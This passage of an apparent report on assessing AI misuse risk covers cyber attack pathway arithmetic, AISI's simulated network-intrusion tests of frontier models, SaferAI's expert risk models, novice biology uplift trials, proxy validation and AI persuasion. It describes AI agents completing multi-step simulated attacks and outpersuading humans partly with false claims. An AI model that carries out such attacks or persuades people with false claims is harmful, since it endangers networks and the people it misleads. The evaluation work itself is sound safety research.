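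A pathway can fail between steps if one step doesn't supply what the next one needs. On a long task, for example, an agent may have to summarise its earlier work to make room for more. If the summary leaves out a password, the next step can fail even though the previous one succeeded. A test that starts each step from a prepared position can't reveal this. Human help, by contrast, makes the pathway more likely to succeed, and the helper doesn't need much skill. The four criminals might see that the model keeps attacking the wrong machine, even if they couldn't attack the right one themselves.

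The 99% figure is also correct only if a model that fails once has the same chance of success on its next try. If the model always fails on a certain kind of network, as GPT-5 always failed on some of METR's tasks, three tries on that kind of network are no better than one.

### Passes that overstate and failures that understate

Models that do well on single steps have often done badly on sequences of steps. In April 2025 Hack The Box held a hacking competition between AI systems and people. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the 403 human teams, but people did far better on the final challenges, which had several steps. This is Hack The Box's own account, and the individual steps in the final challenges may also have been harder, so the need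 to combine steps may not explain the whole difference.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how models that can write code or analyse a network often fail when they have to put such tasks in order, follow a branching plan or repair the results of their own mistakes. Irregular infers that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but tests that miss these failures would seem to overestimate it.

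Another reason single-task tests can underestimate the risk is that an actor doesn't have to use the model for every step. If a model never manages to enter a company's network but is good at everything after that, the product of its step scores is zero. But the ransom group could buy a stolen password, as the attackers do in one of the nine cyber scenarios that SaferAI modelled, and use the model for the rest. It could also use someone else's software, or skip a step altogether, as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy allowed the models to do.

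An actor can also combine models. Suppose model A succeeds at entering a network 80% of the time and at spreading through it 10% of the time, while model B has these rates reversed. Each model alone completes both steps in 8% of attempts, so two developers could each report a reassuring result. A group that used A to enter and B to spread would succeed in 64% of attempts, if the hand-over worked.

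An attacker could plausibly use different models for different steps. The AI Security Institute used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a computer system and found that they had different strengths. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that built on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. Developers can't test every combination of models, but they could at least replace their model's result on its worst step with the best result that any available model achieves on that step.

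### AISI's 32-step network attack

An end-to-end test avoids most of this arithmetic by having the model attempt the whole pathway. The best-documented example is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, in which the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The 32 steps start with reconnaissance, include stealing credentials and moving between machines, and end with taking the data. As *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and allows each run up to 100 million tokens.

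This is the network from the Mythos Preview test described earlier. It has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also planted a route to the database.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview an average of 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. After further testing, AISI reported that a later version of the same model finished in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and in three of ten according to AISI's later report.

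AISI has since tested newer models with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026, updated in August) reports that the two most reliable models finished in six and seven of ten attempts, and that the leading US models completed 28.5 steps on average. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights are now publicly available, reached step 17 on average and finished once.

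Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for the underlying success rate.

| Model | Finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Most reliable model by August 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

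Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for the true success rate. At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. This interval overlaps heavily with the one for six successes in ten. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, one version would beat the other by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, which is better evidence that it had improved.

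The intervals cover only the variation between runs on one network, so even a thousand runs on The Last Ones wouldn't show how often a model could attack other companies. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came close to completing The Last Ones on average. The model never solved Zero Energy.

The average number of steps completed is also easy to misread. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that completes 16 of the 32 steps has therefore done less than half the work. If all steps were equally hard and independent, and each run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. Under those assumptions, that would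 happen about 9% of the time, but it is the expected result if the later steps are harder.

The same simple model helps explain why success on long attacks can rise so suddenly. An AI model needs a success rate of 96.3% at each of the 32 steps to finish 30% of runs, and 98.4% to finish 60%. This improvement of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of completed attacks, but it would be hard to detect in tests of single steps.

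### SaferAI's way of putting numbers on the whole

An end-to-end test still doesn't give the expected harm, because it leaves out how many people attempt the attack and how much damage each success does. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI try to estimate all the factors that determine expected harm. They start with baseline values, drawn mostly from historical data, that assume AI gives attackers no real help. Then they estimate how each value would change with an AI system of a given ability.

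Murray and colleagues measure that ability with indicators, which are benchmark results that experts can connect to particular parts of an attack. Their cyber models use two benchmarks. Cybench, the set of hacking challenges described earlier, informs the factors that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools. BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find, informs the factors that involve exploiting flaws in working systems. Murray and colleagues rank the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and use the hardest task a system can solve as the measure of its overall ability.

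Murray and colleagues chose these benchmarks because the scoring is objective and models could not yet solve everything in them. But neither benchmark includes social engineering, which means deceiving people instead of machines. The estimates for one of the nine scenarios, email fraud by amateurs, therefore depend on the assumption that a model's skill at hacking challenges indicates how well it can deceive an employee. They acknowledge this limitation.

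The estimates come from a Delphi process, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, each giving a best guess and a range for every factor. In the ransom example, an expert might say that a model able to solve a certain Cybench task would raise the group's chance of spreading from 10% to 25%, and that the true figure probably lies between 15% and 40%.

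SaferAI then combines the estimates in a Bayesian network. For a cyber attack, the network links the steps to the outcome, and the attack succeeds only if every step does. SaferAI uses Monte Carlo sampling to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result. A computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's range, calculates the annual damage, and repeats this many times. It does the same for every expert and pools the results into a distribution, from which an analyst can read, for example, the chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

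The width of that distribution depends on whether the errors are related. In the ransom calculation, which gave $10 million a year, suppose the estimates for the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of success and the damage per attack could each be three times too high or too low. If the four errors are independent, the combined range is a factor of 9 either way, or about $1.1 million to $90 million. This assumes that each estimate is uncertain in proportion to its size, as with a lognormal distribution. If an expert who is too pessimistic about one estimate is equally pessimistic about all four, the factor is 81, and the range is about $120,000 to $810 million. Sampling each expert separately, as SaferAI does, at least keeps each expert's estimates together.

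Murray and colleagues found that AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that systems able to solve every benchmark task would increase it significantly further. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Among the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, AI helped most with initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

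Murray and colleagues chose the nine scenarios partly because they expected AI to make a difference in them, so finding uplift in seven doesn't show how much of cybercrime AI makes worse. The two without uplift are arguably the more surprising result. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. For the others, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and asked one human expert to look for implausible values. In the scenario where they could compare the two, the simulated experts agreed closely with the humans about probabilities but gave lower estimates for quantities and for total risk. The simulated experts were also more certain, especially about highly capable AI.

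The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already works 60% of the time, AI can multiply its success rate by at most 1.67, but an expert could estimate that AI will multiply the number of attackers by ten. The experts also disagreed more about AI that could solve harder tasks.

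This is a problem for capability testing, because a better test of hacking skill would mostly improve the estimates that experts already agree on. How many people will take up ransomware once it becomes easy depends on motives, policing and other sources of income. Attackers also change their plans in response to defences, the same difficulty that reviewers saw in the US government's bioterrorism model.

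In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. In their paper on the general method, they are more optimistic and expect the approach to support confident claims about total risk. The cyber report's advice seems right for now. The comparisons are more useful than the totals, for instance in deciding which estimate needs better evidence. Publishing numbers also makes mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and annual statistics show no change, analysts know that some part of the model is wrong.

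### End-to-end tests against component tests

The main advantage of an end-to-end test is that it includes planning, hand-overs and recovery from mistakes, which component tests leave out, but it can still omit important parts of the pathway. Zero Energy has more defences than The Last Ones, such as software that monitors individual machines, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the network also has no planted route, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which implies a success rate of at least 74% there, by the same method as in the table.

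However, Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes an AISI statement that the faulty router meant the models in effect began inside a compromised network, though without login credentials. The test therefore provides little evidence about how they would get that far, and AISI plans to run the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Help Net Security adds that the evaluators had switched off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation, and didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected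 organisation. He also suggested that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Most of the expense of an end-to-end test is in building it, and AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. The runs are cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full 100-million-token run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. To estimate a success rate of about 30% to within ten percentage points, an evaluator needs about 81 runs, which would cost under $7,000 at the Opus price. That excludes staff time and the cost of running the network, but the cost of tokens still seems a poor reason to stop at ten runs.

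End-to-end tests are least informative when the model fails. AISI built Cooling Tower to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish it because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came before the industrial systems, so the test revealed almost nothing about its ability to attack them. Someone who saw only the final score might have wrongly concluded that the model was bad at such attacks.

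Even a record of where the model stopped may not show why. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going. An evaluator could find out by starting fresh runs at step 12, with everything the model should have collected by then. If the model succeeds, it has the skill and its problem is sustaining the attack. If it still fails, the step itself is the obstacle, and the developer can watch for a later model that gets past it.

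Scores need the same kind of breakdown. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* argues that evaluators can't score a whole operation the way they score a single task, and extends the company's scoring system to complete scenarios. AISI's milestones serve a similar purpose.

Developers can check the two kinds of test against each other. They would predict the end-to-end result from the component scores, under each plausible assumption about retries, detection and hand-overs, and then run the whole attack a few times. Suppose the model with ten scores of 90% finishes three attempts out of ten. The interval for its success rate, 7% to 65%, excludes the 99% predicted for three tries with no unnoticed failures and the 72% predicted for occasional detection, but none of the other four assumptions in the table. About a hundred runs, with 30 successes, would narrow the interval to roughly 21% to 40% and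 exclude two more, the unnoticed failures at 58% and the human rescuer at 60%. That would leave 35% and 22%, which differ only in whether hand-overs fail, and evaluators could look for failed hand-overs in the records of the failed runs.

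## Checking whether proxy tasks track the real bottlenecks

The calculations so far assume that a test measures whatever is stopping the attacker. In biology, experts disagree about what that is. A model that answers troubleshooting questions better than a virologist is alarming if novices fail because they don't know what to do when an experiment goes wrong, but much less so if they fail because they have never handled the equipment or can't find colleagues and materials.

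### What stops novices in biology

The best-known test of practical knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed with 57 virologists. Its 322 multiple-choice questions cover problems that come up in laboratory work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that few people have been able to do this work because it is hard to learn, and that AI could now remove that barrier for amateurs. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that nearly every model outscored virologists with PhDs. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told TIME that models used to have theoretical knowledge but were now gaining practical knowledge too.

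The opposing view draws on the history of weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who have both written such histories, argue that written instructions were rarely enough, and that programmes also depended on hands-on skill, access to materials, and organisations that could keep a team of specialists working together. Aum Shinrikyo is a common example, since it had money and trained scientists but never produced an effective biological weapon. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, makes a similar argument about individuals. Laboratory work relies on muscle memory and on knowing how things should look and feel, which people learn from a mentor. Knowledge like this, which is hard to put into words, is usually called tacit knowledge.

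The two views partly overlap. An experienced researcher who recognises why an experiment failed is using tacit knowledge, but can often explain the answer to someone else. A model could supply that explanation even if it couldn't improve anyone's manual skill. An evaluator therefore can't work out what to test from a threat model that lists the bottleneck only as "tacit knowledge".

### What the developers' tests could show

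Planned Obsolescence's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* points out that even if a model ranks in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad contestants, sceptics can reply that anyone could have looked up the answers. OpenAI used more practical tests for o1-preview, released in September 2024. It concluded that the model couldn't meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons, because it couldn't replace hands-on laboratory skills. OpenAI cited three multiple-choice tests as evidence. It was also preparing a laboratory study of this question, but released the model before the study finished.

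Luca Righetti examined those tests in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He proposed that a proxy test supports the claim that a model can't help a novice only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. None of the three tests met both conditions.

| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting problems in laboratory protocols | Probably | No. It scored 81%, and experts with Google score about 79% |
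| Obscure practical knowledge | Possibly | Unclear. It scored 69%, and OpenAI gave no expert score |
| Predicting the results of DNA assembly | No | Partly. It scored 39%, experts score 60% and guessing gives 20% |

The 69% score could be close to an expert's if the test contains many faulty questions. Righetti notes that only 43% of the virology questions in one popular benchmark were free of errors. In the last test, experts used specialised software and could break each problem into parts, while o1-preview had to answer in one go.

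In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI later reviewed biological evaluation at eight AI developers. They found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached or passed expert level on most of the public question sets. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of these because it is difficult even for specialists and aims to test tacit knowledge. They found no published biological evaluations from four developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

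Many of the other evaluations were too opaque to judge. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for serious concern was five times that, or 125%. If the scale ends at 100%, no model could reach the threshold. Anthropic hadn't said where the scale ended, though publishing that seems unlikely to help a terrorist.

Ho and Berg pointed out that a low score on a knowledge test is good evidence of low risk, but a high score is ambiguous. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model can really help novices. A model that can help would pass the test 95% of the time, and one that can't would still pass 60% of the time. A fail lowers the developer's estimate to 3%, but a pass raises it only to 28%. Once every new model passes, the test no longer provides evidence of low risk, and the passes are only weak evidence of danger.

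Anthropic was in roughly this position when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It added stronger safeguards, which it called precautionary and provisional, because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people who have basic technical training. Ho and Berg largely agreed with the decision, though they thought there was only weak evidence that models could enable amateurs. They also doubted that physical skill was as decisive as some sceptics claim, because virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles.

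Developers accept part of the sceptics' argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that information may not be enough for someone without a laboratory or materials. It therefore recommends using the novice threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further tests or safeguards, and basing that decision on several kinds of evidence. Using the threshold this way is reasonable when the safeguard is a filter with few drawbacks. It would be harder to defend as a reason to withhold a useful model for years. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) opposes mandatory assessments that lack a sound theoretical or methodological basis.

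### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Righetti was a senior author. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders, neither of which had authority over the design.

The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All 153 received four hours of training in how to use AI models. Hong and colleagues then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Both groups worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The staff who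 judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | One-sided *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.76 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
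| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The last row, which appears to show a clear benefit, leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. If having AI affected who kept coming, the two groups of regular attenders may no longer be comparable.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. People with AI also tended to get further, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

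The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't turn ordinary novices into people who could reliably do this work within two months. It also makes a very large effect unlikely, but it was too small to show that AI makes no difference. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead, at 7.8%. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

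Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, a ratio of 2.15. For the main outcome, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio they planned for. But clearly fewer people finished than they had expected.

### What the trial means for the dispute

Sceptics can point out that about 95% of the people who used the models in the trial didn't finish, even though those models included some of the strongest available on virology questions. The AI group also became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping, although the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading.

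Other results are harder for the sceptics to explain. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but over half of the internet group managed it. The novices struggled more with molecular cloning, where the models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials. A better model could fix these errors of knowledge and calculation. Molecular cloning was also the only one of the five tasks that the internet group completed more often than the group using models.

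The trial provides almost no evidence about organisation or access to materials, because participants received a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory to choose from. This made the work easier than it would be for a real group. But participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study outside the sessions, while a determined group could work for a year. People in the AI group also varied widely in how much they used the models. About 40% never showed a model an image of their work, although heavier users did no better at cell culture.

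In a computer-only study, Scale AI found that novices with AI outperformed an internet-only group on nearly all tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. The novices with AI also outperformed experts on several benchmarks. A designer who had only that study would probably conclude that AI had removed the bottleneck. Together with the laboratory trial, however, the study suggests that AI removed one obstacle and left others in place.

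Newer models might produce a different result, but their higher scores on virology questions are weak evidence for this, since the earlier models already beat most experts. SecureBio reported in April 2026 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. Progress on the kind of problem where models failed to help the novices is better evidence. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists three open-weight models that succeeded in every attempt on a computer-based test of DNA design. The test has only ten problems and nobody checked the designs in a laboratory, but it is closer than the virology questions to the obstacle the trial revealed.

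Hands-on work could also become less of a bottleneck without novices gaining any skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early cases in which AI directs experiments and people carry them out, and suggests that machines may eventually do the physical work. A threat model that assumes hands-on skill is necessary should therefore include a regularly reviewed record of who can use an automated laboratory.

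### A smaller trial of written plans

Before releasing its model Beam with open weights, Reflection AI ran its own trial to test whether Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3, which anyone can already download.

| | Trial by Hong and colleagues | Beam trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, half of them from biological fields | 20 people with no scientific or technical education |
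| Comparison | AI plus internet against internet alone | Beam against Kimi K3 |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Five hours |
| Work | Laboratory tasks | A written plan involving one dangerous virus |
| Result | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks | Median score of zero in both groups |

Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6, but a single Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

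That conclusion goes too far, because nobody in the trial worked without AI. The median is also a poor summary for this purpose. One capable group is enough to cause harm, so the person who scored 56 deserves more attention than the eight who scored nothing. (Whether the plan would have worked is another matter.)

Refusals may explain some of Beam's low scores. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk biological requests that it should have refused, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. If Beam users scored zero because the model refused to help, the trial measured a safeguard that a malicious user could remove from the public weights.

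On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 scored 60%, about twice SecureBio's expert reference score of 31%. Yet 17 of the 20 people who used these models in the trial didn't produce a plan that earned any points. As in the laboratory trial, people using a model that gave expert-level answers didn't produce expert-level work.

### Puzzles and real operations in cyber security

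Many cyber assessments have a similar problem because they rely on hacking puzzles, which always have a solution, while real attackers may find no way in. Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda argued in 2025 that to estimate cyber risk, assessors need to know whether attackers would adopt a model and how much damage it would add, as well as what it can do.

In the ransom example, the number of successful attacks depends on how many groups adopt the model, which the designer cannot predict from any puzzle score. The 100 groups carry out 10 successful attacks a year without the model and would carry out 40 if all of them used it. If only 10% use it, the total is 13, and if 80% do, it is 34.

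The part of this criticism about skill has weakened since 2025, because models have completed long simulated attacks from start to finish. The gap between tests and real attacks is also smaller than in biology, because a command that works on a realistic test network will often work on a real one, and entering it takes no manual skill. It is still uncertain how models fare against defenders who respond, and which attackers will use them. On the second point, Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence from AI companies that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in their operations.

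Puzzles can still be a useful first test because they are easy to run. If a model can't solve simple ones with good tools and many attempts, it is unlikely to manage an attack that requires the same skills. But a group that can buy a working attack program gains little from a model that can write one, even if the model scores well on the puzzles.

### How to validate a proxy

An evaluator can check an easy-to-run proxy task against a more realistic test. For the ransom example, they could give several models both a set of puzzles and a full simulated attack, then see whether the models that do better on one also do better on the other. The number of models limits what this can show. With five models, the correlation has to be at least 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 0.44 for 20 models.

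The test also has to involve people if the threat model does. Righetti cites a set of biology questions on which novices scored 20% to 30% with the internet and 50% to 70% with GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported a score of about zero for GPT-4o alone. The questions or the marking may have changed. If neither changed, the model's score was a very poor guide to what a novice could do with it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

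Trials with people can give inconsistent results. Vaccaro and colleagues list two Anthropic trials in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Scores with AI were 2.1 times those without it in the trial that Anthropic published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 1.5 times in a later trial of the same model. Only the first result was statistically significant. If similar trials of one model can differ this much, a developer shouldn't read much into a small difference between two models.

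For harms that nobody can test directly, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similarity index. They describe each task by 18 numbers between 0 and 1, such as how much expertise it takes and how easily others would detect it. A weighted formula then compares the proxy with the harmful task. In their biological example the index is *S* = 0.78, and a second formula converts this into the probability that the proxy is valid:

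P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59*S*)) ≈ 0.88

The 0.75 and 1.59 are illustrative values, not estimates from data, but they largely determine the result. With these values, a proxy with no similarity to the harmful task (*S* = 0) would still have a 68% chance of being valid, and one with *S* = 1 would have a 91% chance.

The index as printed is flawed because doubling all the weights halves its value. In the example, equal weights give an index of 1.08 if they add up to one, but 0.06 if each is set to one. The usual cosine formula for comparing lists of numbers doesn't have this problem and gives 0.90 in both cases.

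The appendix also sets a low standard for calling a proxy "valid". It requires a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the harmful task. At that minimum, one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. The main text suggests a standard of 25%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Distinguishing even a correlation of 0.25 from zero would take about 62 pairs of tasks. Each pair requires an uplift study on the proxy and another on the harmful task, and nobody can run the latter for the most dangerous tasks.

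Vaccaro and colleagues present all this as an example that needs testing. For now, the list of 18 features is probably more useful than the index, because a designer can use it to find where a proxy differs from the real step. In their example, the proxy and the harmful task score similarly on expertise and knowledge of biology but very differently on detectability and scale. The designer would know to look for separate evidence about whether an attacker could avoid detection.

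A laboratory can check part of the chain without any novices. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes how SecureBio has had AI-written protocols tested in real laboratories. If experienced staff follow a model's harmless instructions and the procedure works, the instructions were good. If novices then fail with the same instructions, the obstacle is probably carrying them out. A multiple-choice score can't distinguish bad instructions from difficulty carrying them out.

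Observed misuse is the most realistic check, but it is mainly available for cyber attacks. For example, Anthropic's study of banned accounts lets developers compare the steps their tests cover with the steps people ask for help with. Developers shouldn't drop a test just because its step rarely appears in these requests, since refusals can hide demand for help with it. In biology there are too few attacks to make this comparison.

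Evaluators can also record what they expect a realistic trial to find before they run it. For the trial by Hong and colleagues, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. The actual rate was about a fifth of the prediction for people with AI and about half of the prediction for those without. Developers rely on the same kind of judgement whenever experts estimate risk from a benchmark score. Comparing a few such predictions with results would show how far to trust later ones.

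## Assessing diffuse harms that have no bottleneck step

The methods described so far assume that an attacker has to complete a difficult step. The ransom group fails if it can't spread through the network, so assessors test whether a model helps with spreading. But suppose hundreds of millions of people ask AI models about money, health, relationships and politics, and get advice that is slightly worse or more slanted than what they would have found otherwise. Each conversation is lawful, and hardly any of them does noticeable damage, but the total harm could be large.

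Diffuse harms with no bottleneck step include mass manipulation, dependence on AI advice, the erosion of shared knowledge, and a gradual loss of human influence as AI systems take over work and decisions.

### Where the threat model breaks down

A manipulation campaign can have a malicious actor, such as a state that wants to swing an election, but a user's dependence on a model usually has none, since the user wants advice and the developer wants a popular product. These harms also have no step that must be completed before harm occurs, and a model can be a slightly bad influence without rare abilities. A developer therefore can't make an inability argument by showing that its model fails at a required step.

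Diffuse harms also have no single moment at which they occur. The severe risks in OpenAI's governance framework include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If a million people each lost $2,000 by following poor financial advice, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would have caused them.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI want their risk models to cover harmful manipulation, but they don't claim that the method works for more diffuse risks whose effects cascade over time, such as labour market disruption. This limit seems sensible. A campaign to manipulate an election can still be described by a number of attempts and a chance of success, but cascading effects are harder to model because they change the numbers that the model takes as fixed. For example, people who rely on AI summaries may stop paying for newspapers. The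 newspapers then employ fewer reporters, which leaves less news for AI models to summarise.

Assessors have other methods, though each leaves something out. The table applies them to dependence on AI advice.

| Method | What assessors would measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure model | People who ask for advice, times the added chance of a bad decision | Effects that build on each other |
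| Test of a contributing behaviour | How often the model makes a personal decision for the user | Whether users follow it |
| Long-run human study | How well people decide after a year with an assistant, compared with people without one | Changes that affect both groups |
| Monitoring of real use | Share of conversations in which users ask permission for everyday choices | What users do afterwards |
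| Society-wide indicators | How many people consult anyone else before a major decision | Whether AI caused the change |

### Exposure multiplied by effect

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of people exposed by the average effect on each. Suppose a model has 1.2 billion users, 1% of them discuss a certain kind of decision with it, and this raises their chance of a harmful choice by half a percentage point:

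1,200,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 60,000 people

An effect this small is very hard to detect. If 10% of people make the harmful choice anyway, a trial would need about 58,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10.5%. A developer could run a respectable trial with 1,000 people, find no effect, and release a model that harms 60,000 people.

The estimate also depends on the baseline. If the same people would otherwise have used a website that raised the chance by 0.3 points, the model adds only 0.2 points, or 24,000 people. If the website would have raised the chance by more than the model does, the model prevents harm.

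An average can also hide harm that is concentrated in a small group. The half-point rise might come entirely from one exposed user in a hundred, whose chance of a harmful choice goes up by 50 percentage points. The total would still be 60,000, but the developer would need to protect a vulnerable minority, and a trial with 1,000 ordinary volunteers might include only ten such people.

### A trial of AI persuasion against experts

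Persuasion is one area where researchers have measured the effect per conversation fairly well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, run by a team largely from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

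| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

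AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

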